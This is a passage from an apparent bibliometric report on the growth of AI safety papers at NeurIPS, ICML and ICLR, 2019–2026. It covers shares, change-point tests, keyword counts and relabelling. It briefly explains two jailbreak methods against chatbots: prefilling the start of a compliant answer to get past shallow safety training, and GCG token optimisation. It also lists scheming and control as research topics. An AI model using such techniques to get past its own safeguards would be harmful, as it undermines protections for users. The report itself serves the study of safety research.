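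Silva and Oduro's data on seven other conferences suggests that the rise wasn't limited to the three largest. If the two projects agreed exactly about NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the other seven would have gone from 8 safety papers out of 3,277 in 2020 (0.2%) to 538 out of 7,841 in 2025 (6.9%). These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one project's counts from the other's, and the same model family did the classifying.

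### Conference growth and share growth

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 83-fold from 2019 to 2025. Splitting this into growth in the share and growth in the conferences gives:

$$\frac{744}{9}\approx 83,\qquad \frac{6.07\%}{0.333\%}\approx 18.2,\qquad \frac{12{,}249}{2{,}701}\approx 4.5,\qquad 18.2\times 4.5\approx 83$$

If safety had kept its 2019 share, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025. If the conferences had stayed at their 2019 size while safety's share rose as it did, they would have accepted about 164.

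From 2019 to 2023, safety papers increased 11-fold, as their share of all papers rose 4.6-fold and the conferences grew 2.5-fold. From 2023 to 2025, safety papers increased 7.4-fold, as their share rose 4.0-fold and the conferences grew 1.9-fold. The share rose by almost as large a multiple in these two years as in the previous four, and the later multiple is more reliable because it starts from a much larger number of safety papers.

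### What a base of nine papers does

Every growth multiple that starts in 2019 depends on that year's count of nine safety papers. The classifier read every accepted paper, but the count is still partly due to chance, because a few papers might have been finished a month later or gone to harsher reviewers.

The usual way to allow for this is to treat the count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for the number of rare, independent events in a fixed period. If λ is the number of safety papers one would expect in an average rerun of 2019, the 95% interval runs between two values of λ. At the lower one, a result of nine or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper one, a result of nine or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

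$$P(X\ge 9\mid\lambda=4.1)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 9\mid\lambda=17.1)=0.025$$

The underlying share in 2019 could therefore have been from 0.15% to 0.63%. The measured share rose 25-fold to 8.3% in 2026, but the true increase could be from 13-fold to 55-fold. Using a later or longer base period narrows this range considerably.

| Base period | Safety papers | Share | Rise to 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
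| 2019 | 9 | 0.33% | 25-fold | 13 to 55 |
| 2019–2021 | 66 | 0.60% | 14-fold | 11 to 18 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.53% | 5.5-fold | 4.5 to 6.7 |

These ranges don't include random variation in the 2026 figure, which adds only about 6% either way with 999 papers. They also don't include misclassification, which could matter more than random variation in the early years.

The 14-fold figure is probably the better one to quote for the whole period, because its starting count is more reliable and isn't a single year with unusually few papers. Silva and Oduro's 13-fold rise from 2020 to 2025 starts from 34 papers, and the same calculation gives a range of 9-fold to 19-fold.

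The share of safety papers rose from 2019 to 2026 even allowing for the uncertainty in the 2019 figure. The increase is 7.7 percentage points if the 2019 share was at the top of its interval and 8.2 if it was at the bottom.

### The AI Index, a keyword count

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows a much flatter trend. It counts papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, at six conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and two that specialise in ethics, AIES and FAccT. The last column repeats the narrow count for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for comparison.

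| Year | All responsible AI, six conferences | Security and safety, six conferences | Narrow safety, three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 162 | 9 |
| 2020 | 489 | 168 | 26 |
| 2021 | 644 | 215 | 31 |
| 2022 | 696 | 285 | 48 |
| 2023 | 992 | 276 | 101 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 521 | 370 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 641 | 744 |

Security and safety papers roughly quadrupled in six years. Stanford HAI calls this the largest and fastest-growing of the four responsible AI subtopics, although privacy grew faster in 2025 (33% against 23%). A paper can belong to several subtopics, and security and safety's share of all subtopic assignments fell from 47% in 2019 to 37% in 2025.

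Safety papers' share of all conference papers changed little. Responsible AI papers made up about 8% of the total at each of the four general conferences in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes the proportion as flat since 2019, except at AAAI, where it fell from around 13% in 2024. Security and safety papers were 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences in 2020 and 4.0% in 2025. That's a 1.3-fold rise, compared with an 8.6-fold rise over the same years in the narrow count at the three conferences.

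The search terms explain much of the difference. Stanford HAI lists 15 for this subtopic in its appendix, including "adversarial attack", "adversarial learning", "attacks", "cybersecurity", "fraud detection", "red teaming", "safety" and "security". Researchers were already writing many papers on adversarial attacks in 2019, mostly against image classifiers, so the count starts high. It also includes papers on detecting credit-card fraud, which the narrow definition excludes.

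The list contains neither "alignment" nor "jailbreak". Many jailbreak papers will match anyway because their abstracts mention attacks or safety, but a paper on training a model to follow human preferences may not. "Interpretability" is on the list for transparency. Interpretability and alignment training together make up 53% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, so the AI Index would put a large share of these papers under another heading or leave them out.

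The AI Index finds papers by keyword and then checks the matches. People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest. Neither check can recover papers that match no keyword.

The AI Index's keyword list probably misses quite a few papers. At the seven machine learning and language conferences in their study, Silva and Oduro classed 6.4% of the 2025 papers as safety and 4.2% as ethics, or 10.6% in total. Their figure excludes robustness and most explainability of ordinary models, much of which the AI Index's keywords are meant to catch, yet the AI Index's total is only about 8%. The narrow count also overtook the AI Index's security and safety count in 2025, even though it covers three conferences and the AI Index covers six. So the AI Index's share may have stayed flat at 8% partly because its keywords are out of date, which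 makes it weaker evidence of relabelling.

### Safety in AI research as a whole

The three conferences publish a tiny fraction of the world's research on AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's Research Almanac covers articles from everywhere that have an English title and abstract, and uses a broad definition of safety. It has gone through three rounds of data:

- ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the number of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000. Annual output rose 315%, or a little over fourfold, and safety made up about 2% of AI research.
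- ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* moved the window to 2018–2023 and found about 45,000 articles, growth of 312%, and again a share of about 2%.
- The current edition covers 2019–2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles. A similar calculation from ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.84 million, so safety's share would be roughly 3%.

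The 2% and 3% figures can't be compared directly, because their windows overlap by four years and the underlying data have changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes improved records of authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. These changes could account for some of the increase.

Growth within the latest edition is a safer comparison, since the figures for the first and last years come from the same data. This doesn't require a world total, because one can compare safety with all AI research in each country. American output on safety grew 66% from 2019 to 2024 while output on AI grew 35%, so safety's share of American AI research rose about 1.2-fold. The same calculation gives 1.5-fold for Britain, 1.7-fold for Germany and 2.1-fold for China, with India an outlier at fivefold.

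These increases are much closer to the AI Index's 1.3-fold increase than to the more than 12-fold rise in the narrow share at the three conferences over the same five years. Under a broad definition, safety's share of AI research has grown moderately, and most of the rapid growth has been in the narrower kind of work. The three conferences accepted 585 narrow safety papers from 2019 to 2024, about 1% of the number of articles that ETO counts as safety.

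ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on language models from 2019 to 2024, with annual output up 886%. Of the ten countries that publish most on safety, only India increased its safety output by a larger percentage.

### Submissions to ICLR

ICLR publishes its submissions, including rejected ones, so they show what people were working on before reviewers chose which papers to accept.

At ICLR, the primary area that includes safety rose only slightly as a share of submissions, from 7.3% in 2024 to 7.7% in 2026. Submissions in the area grew 2.8-fold, while ICLR's total grew 2.7-fold. Over the same period, safety papers' share of accepted papers at the three conferences doubled.

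A rough calculation suggests that authors now submit many safety papers under other areas. ICLR accepted 27% of its 2026 submissions. At that rate, the area's 1,512 submissions would yield about 415 accepted papers, including those on fairness and privacy. But if 8.3% of ICLR's 5,355 accepted papers were about safety, the same share as at ICLR and ICML together, about 445 were on safety alone. Reviewers might have accepted an unusually high share of the area's submissions, but more likely, authors submitted many of the safety papers under language models or interpretability. If so, the area's flat share is a poor measure of how much safety research people are submitting.

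Another weakness of submission shares is that the total includes many papers with little chance of acceptance. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. They say many of these papers clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content. If such papers cluster in certain topics, they will distort shares of submissions far more than shares of acceptances.

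### The incomplete year and the coming break

The 2026 figures will change once someone classifies the NeurIPS papers. If NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% were about safety, it would add about 440 safety papers, bringing the 2026 total to roughly 1,440.

Safety's 2026 share, currently 8.3%, could also change once NeurIPS is included. ICLR takes submissions in September of the year before the meeting and NeurIPS in May of the same year, so the figure without NeurIPS is weighted towards older work. If safety's share is still rising, the complete figure should be somewhat higher.

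However, the NeurIPS main track may lose some safety papers to the conference's separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which is now called the "Evaluations & Datasets Track". Testing models for dangerous behaviour is a common kind of safety research, and researchers who design such tests may submit them there because of the new name.

A larger break comes with ICLR 2027. ICLR set its paper deadline for 25 September 2026 and will announce decisions on 16 December, so there are no accepted papers to count yet. When there are, they will have passed through two new limits, which ICLR introduced to protect its reviewers from a flood of submissions:

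1. No author may appear on more than 20 submissions.
2. An author may be on only one submission in which nobody is a qualified reviewer. This mainly affects people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field.

The 20-paper limit should hardly affect accepted papers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted.

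The second limit matters more, but its effect on acceptances is probably still modest. Based on ICLR's percentages, an estimated 460 of the 5,355 papers accepted in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. About 40% of such submissions came from people who had submitted several. If the same was true of the accepted papers, the rule could have excluded at most about 180 of them, and fewer in practice, since each author could still have submitted one.

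Suppose 8.3% of ICLR's papers were about safety and all 180 had vanished. The share would have risen to 8.6% if none of the 180 were about safety, or fallen to 8.0% if they were twice as likely as other papers to be about safety. Either change is small compared with the recent growth of about two points a year.

The effect on submissions could be much greater. The same 40% comes to around 1,600 submissions in 2026, or 8% of the total, and ICLR expected much higher numbers for 2027 without a limit. A fall in submissions to the safety area in 2027 therefore wouldn't show that interest had fallen. Some of the excluded papers will presumably go to ICML or NeurIPS and raise the counts there.

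The limits might affect safety research more than older topics. ICLR acknowledges that they may constrain established researchers from other disciplines who have published outside its list of recognised conferences, and safety attracts people from policy, philosophy and security. A newcomer working with an experienced machine learning researcher would usually be unaffected, because the co-author would qualify as a reviewer.

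ICLR has also asked experienced authors to submit fewer, more ambitious papers, which could lower the count in every topic. Safety's share of accepted papers is the figure most likely to stay comparable despite these changes. Someone could check this by applying the 2027 limits to the 2026 submissions, which are public, and measuring how much the rules alone change safety's share.

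## When safety became a recognised area

Safety became a recognised area of machine learning in about 2024. Its share of accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose 2.7-fold that year, and a safety paper won a best-paper award at ICML. The conferences' topic lists give less consistent dates. NeurIPS listed "AI Safety" as early as 2020, while ICML's calls for papers in 2023 and 2024 did not mention safety.

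A subject has **recognition** when the wider field treats it as an ordinary part of its work, so that researchers can publish on it without first arguing that it belongs. There are at least four ways to test for this:

1. **Share:** the subject's accepted share rises clearly above its earlier level and stays there for several years.
2. **Name:** the conference lists the subject in its call for papers or among the primary areas on its submission form.
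3. **Prizes and prominent slots:** committees give awards to papers on the subject, or organisers choose it for tutorials and invited talks.
4. **Returning authors:** a body of researchers publishes on the subject repeatedly.

A subject can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest. Organisers can list a subject before anyone has written papers on it. A prize depends on a few people's judgement (ICLR's awards committee had nine members in 2025). A subject's share of papers can rise during a fashion, when authors write one paper on it and move on.

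A small group can also keep publishing for years without its share growing. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and decide, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. These shares work out at 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, so the topic's share fell because the number of other safety papers grew.

### The share of accepted papers

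Safety's share of papers at the three conferences grew by a factor of about 1.6 from 2022 to 2023, 2.7 from 2023 to 2024, 1.5 from 2024 to 2025 and 1.4 from 2025 to 2026. It has not fallen back since 2024, so the rise counts as sustained so far.

Any fixed threshold gives a somewhat arbitrary date. A threshold of 1% gives 2023, although 2022 missed it by only two papers. A 2% threshold gives 2024, and a 5% threshold gives 2025. A better approach is a change-point test, which estimates the year when the pattern of growth changed.

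The simplest version compares two descriptions of the data. In one, the share grows by the same percentage every year. In the other, it does the same but also makes a single jump:

$$\ln s_t = a + bt + c\,[t\ge\tau]$$

Here *s*ₜ is the share in year *t*, *b* is the steady growth rate and *c* is the size of the jump. The bracket equals 1 from year τ onwards and 0 before it. The test has three steps:

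1. Fit the steady-growth version, with *c* set to zero, and measure how badly it misses the data.
2. Fit the version with a jump at each possible date. Eight yearly points have seven gaps between them, so there are seven candidates.
3. Take the best candidate and check whether it improves the fit by more than chance would. The bar is higher than for a single date, because the best of seven will usually look good even when nothing has changed.

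The fit should give more weight to years with more safety papers, since a count of 999 varies proportionally much less by chance than a count of 9. The chi-squared statistic can then measure the misfit, and it should be around 5 or 6 if the description is right and the counts differ from it only by chance.

Steady growth alone fits the data poorly, with a misfit of 44. Adding a jump in 2024 cuts the misfit to 3.7. The next-best option, a drop in 2026, cuts it only to 29, and a jump in 2023 only to 37. The 2024 jump improves the fit by 40, compared with the improvement of about 7 needed to meet the usual 5% standard after searching seven dates. In the fitted model with this jump, the share grows by 40% a year throughout and, on top of that growth, doubles once between 2023 and 2024.

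This makes eight points look more informative than they are, because the calculation assumes that only chance in the counts moves the share off a smooth curve. Changes in research fashion can move it too. One can allow for them by estimating the usual scatter from the data, giving each year equal weight. The p-value, the probability of an improvement this large if there were no jump, is then about 0.02 for someone who picked 2024 in advance, but could be as high as 0.13 for someone who searched all seven dates, which is weak evidence.

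The data also don't show whether the change was a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. Measured in percentage points, the share was nearly flat until 2022 and has risen by about 2.3 points a year since 2023, which looks like a lasting change of pace. Both versions put the change between the 2023 and 2024 proceedings, but their projections for 2027 differ. The version with a jump, which assumes steady 40% growth, would take the share to 11.7%, and a straight line would take it to 10.6%.

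Splitting the data by conference would give 23 points instead of 8, and because the conferences take papers in different months, it could date the change to within a few months.

No version of the test can distinguish a change in research from a change in what the classifier counts. The narrow share would also jump if many researchers switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots within a year.

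### From an event to the proceedings

Conference papers lag behind the events that inspire them. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2019) set a deadline of 23 May for a meeting that opened over six months later, on 8 December. ICML also has a gap of about six months between deadline and meeting. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 set a deadline of 24 September 2025 and scheduled decisions for 25 January, with the meeting in the spring.

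The research comes before all this, and authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference, which adds several months. Resubmission is common enough that in 2020 NeurIPS asked authors to declare whether another venue had rejected their paper in the past year.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table shows how long authors had between its release and each deadline.

| Conference | Papers due | Time after ChatGPT's release |
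|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | two months before it |
| ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 | eight weeks |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | under six months |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | ten months |
| ICML 2024 | 1 February 2024 | fourteen months |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | over seventeen months |

No paper submitted to ICLR 2023, and few at ICML 2023, could have been a response to ChatGPT. ICML's organisers did respond in their call for papers (ICML, 2023), which banned text written by ChatGPT and similar models except as part of an experiment. The call's list of topics did not mention language models or safety. A year later, ICML (2024) allowed authors to use such models as writing aids.

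ICLR and ICML supplied 3,401 of the 6,619 papers in the 2023 count, or 51%, so about half of the year's papers fall "before" and half "after". If those two conferences had kept the 2022 safety share of 0.96%, they would have accepted about 33 of the year's 101 safety papers, and NeurIPS would have accepted the other 68. Safety's share at NeurIPS would then have been 2.1%, more than double the 2022 level. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a yearly total can hide a rise that began in the second half of the year.

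The change-point test puts the jump in 2024, the first full year that could reflect ChatGPT. ChatGPT's timing gives some reason to have picked 2024 in advance, and so to prefer the p-value of 0.02. Silva and Oduro also place the turn between 2023 and 2024, and note that this fits other scholars' accounts, which date safety's rise in institutions to 2023.

The match in timing is less informative about causes. The cause, whatever it was, affected papers finished from about September 2023 more than those finished by May 2023. ChatGPT could explain that difference, but so could other language models and several efforts to build the field.

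Workshops can respond faster than the main track. NextGenAISafety (2024), an ICML workshop on the safety of the latest AI models, accepted submissions until 30 May and met on 26 July, less than two months later.

### Names in the calls for papers

NeurIPS was early to list safety as a subject area. The NeurIPS (2019) list of subject areas has no entry for safety or alignment, and puts fairness and privacy under "Applications", alongside robotics and speech recognition. The NeurIPS (2020) list moves fairness and privacy to a new heading, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", and adds a third entry, "AI Safety". It was one of about 160 entries that authors could choose as their primary area.

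The new entry probably had little to do with the number of safety papers, since the three conferences accepted only nine in 2019. It came with a wider effort to make researchers think about the consequences of their work. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) also required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact and allowed rejection on ethical grounds alone.

By 2023, NeurIPS had shortened its list, and safety no longer had a separate place on it. Safety was instead one of six examples under "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", between privacy and strategic behaviour.

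ICML took longer to list safety. In 2023 and 2024 its closest heading was "Trustworthy Machine Learning", with accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples. These are close to the usual meaning of the phrase, which the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a group that promotes such research, defines as work on models that are explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal and robust. ICML (2025) kept the heading but dropped accountability and added interpretability and safety.

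The table gives the wording by conference and year. Calls for papers and submission forms sometimes differ, so the table also lists the source of each entry.

| Conference | Year | How the list treats safety |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | No entry |
| NeurIPS | 2020 | "AI Safety" as a separate entry (call and form) |
| NeurIPS | 2023, 2024 | One of six examples under social and economic aspects (call) |
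| ICLR | 2024 | With fairness and privacy under societal considerations (form) |
| ICLR | 2025 | The same, with "alignment" added (form) |
| ICLR | 2026 | With fairness and privacy, without "alignment" (call) |
| ICML | 2023, 2024 | Not mentioned (call) |
| ICML | 2025 | One of six examples under trustworthy machine learning (call) |
| ICML | 2026 | A separate entry under social aspects (form) |

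Of the three conferences, only ICLR lists "alignment" by name, and only on its submission form, starting in 2025. The 2026 form still listed it, but that year's call for papers did not. Someone who read only the calls would therefore miss that alignment had become an official topic.

The growth in safety papers clearly didn't coincide with conferences listing safety as a subject. NeurIPS listed it about four years before the surge in papers, and safety's share of papers at the three conferences was the same in 2021 as in 2020. ICML listed it only after safety papers had increased. Listing a subject may help it a little, for instance by directing papers to suitable reviewers, but it didn't set off rapid growth in 2020 and wasn't needed for rapid growth in 2024.

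Naming safety as a subject also doesn't settle what it includes. ICML's 2026 safety category contains a method for detecting AI-generated images and an attack that causes chatbots to make factual errors, neither of which is obviously safety research under the narrow definition. A paper on aligning models with conflicting human preferences is listed under large language models, even though its keywords include "AI safety".

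Searching conference documents for the word "safety" would also be misleading. The code of ethics in the 2026 NeurIPS handbook has a section called "Safety", but it covers every author's duty to consider whether their technology could injure or kill people.

### Prizes and prominent slots

The first major prize came in 2024. MATS reports that its researchers contributed to a paper on AI safety via debate that won a best-paper award at ICML that year. In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that people could use such debates to supervise systems with more knowledge than their own.

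The following spring, ICLR 2025 gave one of its three outstanding paper awards to *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, where a refusal begins. If an attacker gets the model past those tokens, for example by writing the start of a compliant answer, the model will often continue with the harmful content.

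According to the abstract in ICLR's press release (2025), the same weakness helps explain why several other attacks work, including some that retrain the model. Qi and colleagues found that extending safety training beyond the opening tokens made models more robust to some common attacks. They also designed a fine-tuning method that keeps changes to those tokens small, so that later training does less damage to the model's safeguards.

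The committee chose from 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had given exceptionally high scores. It ranked the finalists on theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour, so the award shows that specialists in other areas found the work excellent by ordinary standards.

One award is still weak evidence that safety had special standing. About 6% of accepted papers in 2025 were on safety, so three papers drawn at random would include at least one safety paper 17% of the time. All three winners were about language models. The other two dealt with how fine-tuning changes a model's answers and how to edit facts stored in a model. The prize may therefore reflect the LLM surge as much as the standing of safety.

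Tutorials are a somewhat stronger sign, because organisers choose topics they expect many attendees to want to learn. AIhub's *What's on the programme at ICML2025* (2025) lists 12 tutorials, of which three covered alignment methods for language models, mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model produces its output internally) and jailbreaking. That is a quarter of the tutorials, compared with 6% of the papers. If each tutorial had a 6% chance of being on safety, three or more of the 12 would be only about 3% of the time. However, tutorials tend to cover language models more than older subjects, and the one on alignment may have been as much about making models useful as about making them safe.

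### Authors who return

Regular meetings suggest that safety researchers had formed a community by 2023. In *ML Safety Social*, a listing for an informal gathering at ICLR 2025, Tamirisa and Bharathi report that earlier gatherings at all three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300 people. This is the organisers' own figure, and many attendees may have been curious visitors who never wrote a safety paper.

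To measure whether safety authors return, it is better to start with everyone who published on safety in one year and count how many do so again within, say, two years. The alternative is to measure the share of a year's safety authors who have published on safety before, but rapid growth can lower that share even if nobody leaves. The conferences accepted only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, and then 370 in 2024 alone. Even if every earlier team had returned with one more paper in 2024, many of that year's authors would have been newcomers.

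### Earlier dates from broader definitions

Bibliometric studies of AI safety published before the surge date the field's rise earlier. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research since 2015. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including explainability, fairness, privacy, ethics, policy, value alignment (making a system pursue what people actually want) and reward hacking (a system exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored).

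Juric and colleagues call interpretability, together with explainable AI, the most important source of growth. Work on ethics had been growing since 2003, while policy had hardly any papers until 2018. Value alignment was small but had suddenly begun to grow, and reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) got little attention. The topics closest to the narrow definition were still small in 2019, which is consistent with the nine papers at the three conferences that year.

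Much of the growth after 2015 was in work on making ordinary prediction software easier to understand. The most common keywords included decision trees (1,017 times), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738), which are older techniques that few people would associate with uncontrollable AI. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers of any journal, 249.

The study's method has two weaknesses for dating when safety became a recognised area. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, which limits false matches but doesn't show how many papers the searches missed. They also counted safety papers without calculating their share of all papers, although they list the growing number of places to publish among the study's limitations.

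2015 is a reasonable date for the growth of a broad literature on trustworthy software, but 2024 is a better date for safety in the narrow sense at the main conferences. Explainability was already a recognised subject in 2016, whether or not anyone called it safety.

Some definitions are stricter than the narrow one. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* is an early collection of work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its compilers found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and following references in review articles. One compiler called the papers of Dan Hendrycks, a researcher known for work on robustness, "very borderline" on the grounds that such work would still happen if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI.

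This standard considers the concern behind a paper as well as its subject, so a jailbreak paper by researchers who only found chatbots interesting to attack might not qualify. A collection built by asking safety organisations would also miss most work by people outside them. If outsiders wrote most of the new papers in 2024, the collection could show little of that year's jump.

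## New research or old research under a new label

The number of safety papers can rise because researchers take up problems nobody had studied, move from one problem to a similar one, or describe the same work in new words. The jump in 2024 therefore doesn't prove that researchers were doing more to make AI safe.

Tests of whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon are an example of new work. Researchers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, to measure a model's knowledge of these subjects and to check whether they have removed it. There was little reason to build such a test in 2019, when language models often drifted off topic within a page.

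**Substitution** means moving to a similar problem. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers. The attacker calculates which tiny changes to the pixels would most mislead the network, makes them and repeats. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the same kind of calculation against a chatbot to choose, token by token, text that makes it comply with a harmful request. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call the two methods direct analogues in *Safetywashing*, a study of the benchmarks that researchers use to measure AI safety. A researcher who switched from PGD to GCG would start adding papers to the narrow count with little change of subject.

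**Relabelling** changes only how research is described. "Scalable oversight" originally meant supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers increasingly use the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, and for making it better at mathematics. Someone already working on mathematical reasoning could adopt the term without changing their research. Ren and colleagues cite only two papers for this shift, so their example shows that relabelling can happen but not how often it does.

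If researchers switched from attacks on image classifiers to other safety topics, a narrow count of safety papers should rise but a broad one should not, because the broad count already includes those attacks. New work should raise both counts. Relabelling is harder to detect because the classifiers used to count papers are given only titles and abstracts, which are what an author would rewrite to relabel a paper.

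### What the papers are about

The table gives the main subjects in the three-conference count and in Silva and Oduro's count of ten conferences.

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
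| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
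| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Everything else | 36 (1.5%) | 132 (6.0%) |

Interpretability is the largest subject in both counts. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of all safety papers. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% in each count, though the split between them differs. A paper that attacks a chatbot to find its weaknesses could reasonably go under either heading, and the two projects evidently classified such papers differently.

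Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk are the subjects closest to catastrophic risk. They make up 1.3% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count and 4.3% of those in the three-conference count. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since 43% of the papers in the three-conference count are from 2026 and none of Silva and Oduro's are. Silva and Oduro also put 91 papers under a separate subject, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, which may include some tests that are listed under dangerous capabilities in the three-conference count.

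These subjects also have few precursors in ordinary machine learning. Researchers could not have relabelled much earlier work as research on scheming, because hardly any related work existed. Most of the papers counted are on subjects related to older research, where substitution and relabelling are possible. A paper on an old subject can still be new work, as many interpretability papers are.

The methods are mostly familiar too. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, 38% analyse a model's internals and 21% design attacks, while about 1% study people. A machine learning researcher moving into safety would already know most of these methods.

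### How the mix has changed

In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending, testing and constraining models, which includes alignment training, rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro attribute the change to the move towards large language models, because red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chatbots.

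Interpretability grew from about 19 papers to about 417, or from 0.3% of all accepted papers to 2.1%, even though its share of safety papers fell. Work on attacks, defences, tests and constraints grew from about 6 papers to about 770, or from 0.1% to 3.8%. It accounts for about three fifths of the growth in safety papers, and interpretability for about a third.

The order of subjects at the start is uncertain, because the three-conference count puts adversarial robustness ahead of interpretability until 2023. That count has only 26 safety papers for 2020, and Silva and Oduro's has 34, so the order depends on decisions about a few papers.

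Silva and Oduro mark the shares for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Their two models agreed on a paper's subject group 85% of the time, so they would probably disagree on about five of the 34 papers. If those five moved from interpretability to attacks and defences, the split would be 14 to 11 instead of 19 to 6. The later rise of attacks and defences to 60% would still be far larger than chance could explain, but the fall in interpretability to 33% would not be.

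The rule on adversarial attacks is another likely source of disagreement. Both projects try to exclude attacks on image classifiers from the safety class, but nearly all attack papers in 2020 were about image classifiers. If the three conferences accepted 150 of these papers and the paper classifier mislabeled ten as safety, those ten would be more than a third of that year's safety papers, enough to make adversarial robustness the largest safety topic.

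The later mix of papers is much more certain because two counts give similar shares. Attacks, defences, tests and constraints make up 58% of the three-conference count over all years and 55% of Silva and Oduro's count.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, whose search ended in November 2023, gives a broader picture of safety research before most of the surge reached print. They sorted its 383 peer-reviewed papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images, and the next largest was about the lack of monitoring, which included interpretability. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, covered the problems most people now associate with AI safety, such as corrigibility and agents that modify their own code.

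Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably not count substitution against the field. They argue that safety engineering has always followed the technology of the day, from aircraft to medicines to the internet, and they compare research on adversarial attacks to cybersecurity. On this view, someone who stops attacking image classifiers and starts attacking chatbots is doing what a safety researcher should do when chatbots become the more important system. That seems right as a defence of the work's value, but the switch doesn't increase the amount of safety research.

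### Topics found without a definition of safety

All of these figures depend on how safety is defined. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, avoided this by deriving topics from the papers themselves. They collected 104,482 papers from 22 conferences and used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering method then found more than 300 groups, which ChatGPT-5 named.

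Papers and citations both grew fastest in safety and robustness topics. Preference alignment, another name for preference training, passed 200 papers a year by 2025. The program had no instruction to treat image classifiers and chatbots differently, so such a rule is unlikely to explain the growth.

However, the data have large gaps. For 2020 they include only 264 papers from a group of five conferences, although three of the five, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted 3,669 that year. For 2025 they include 7,269 papers from the same group, barely more than ICML and ICLR alone accepted, so NeurIPS is probably missing. Xue and colleagues calculate each topic's growth rate from 2023 to 2025, and their whole collection shrank by 13% over that period. A topic that kept its share would have shrunk too, which makes the growth of safety topics more impressive. But the clusters are built from authors'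 own words, so relabelled papers could make a cluster grow as easily as new ones could.

### The argument from the flat 8%

Stanford HAI's keyword count, which has responsible AI at a steady 8% or so of papers at the general conferences, can be made into an argument that safety's growth is mostly relabelling:

1. Responsible AI made up about the same share of papers in 2025 as in 2019.
2. Responsible AI, as Stanford HAI counts it, includes the research that narrow counts call safety.
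3. Narrow safety rose from 0.3% of papers to 6.1% over the same years.
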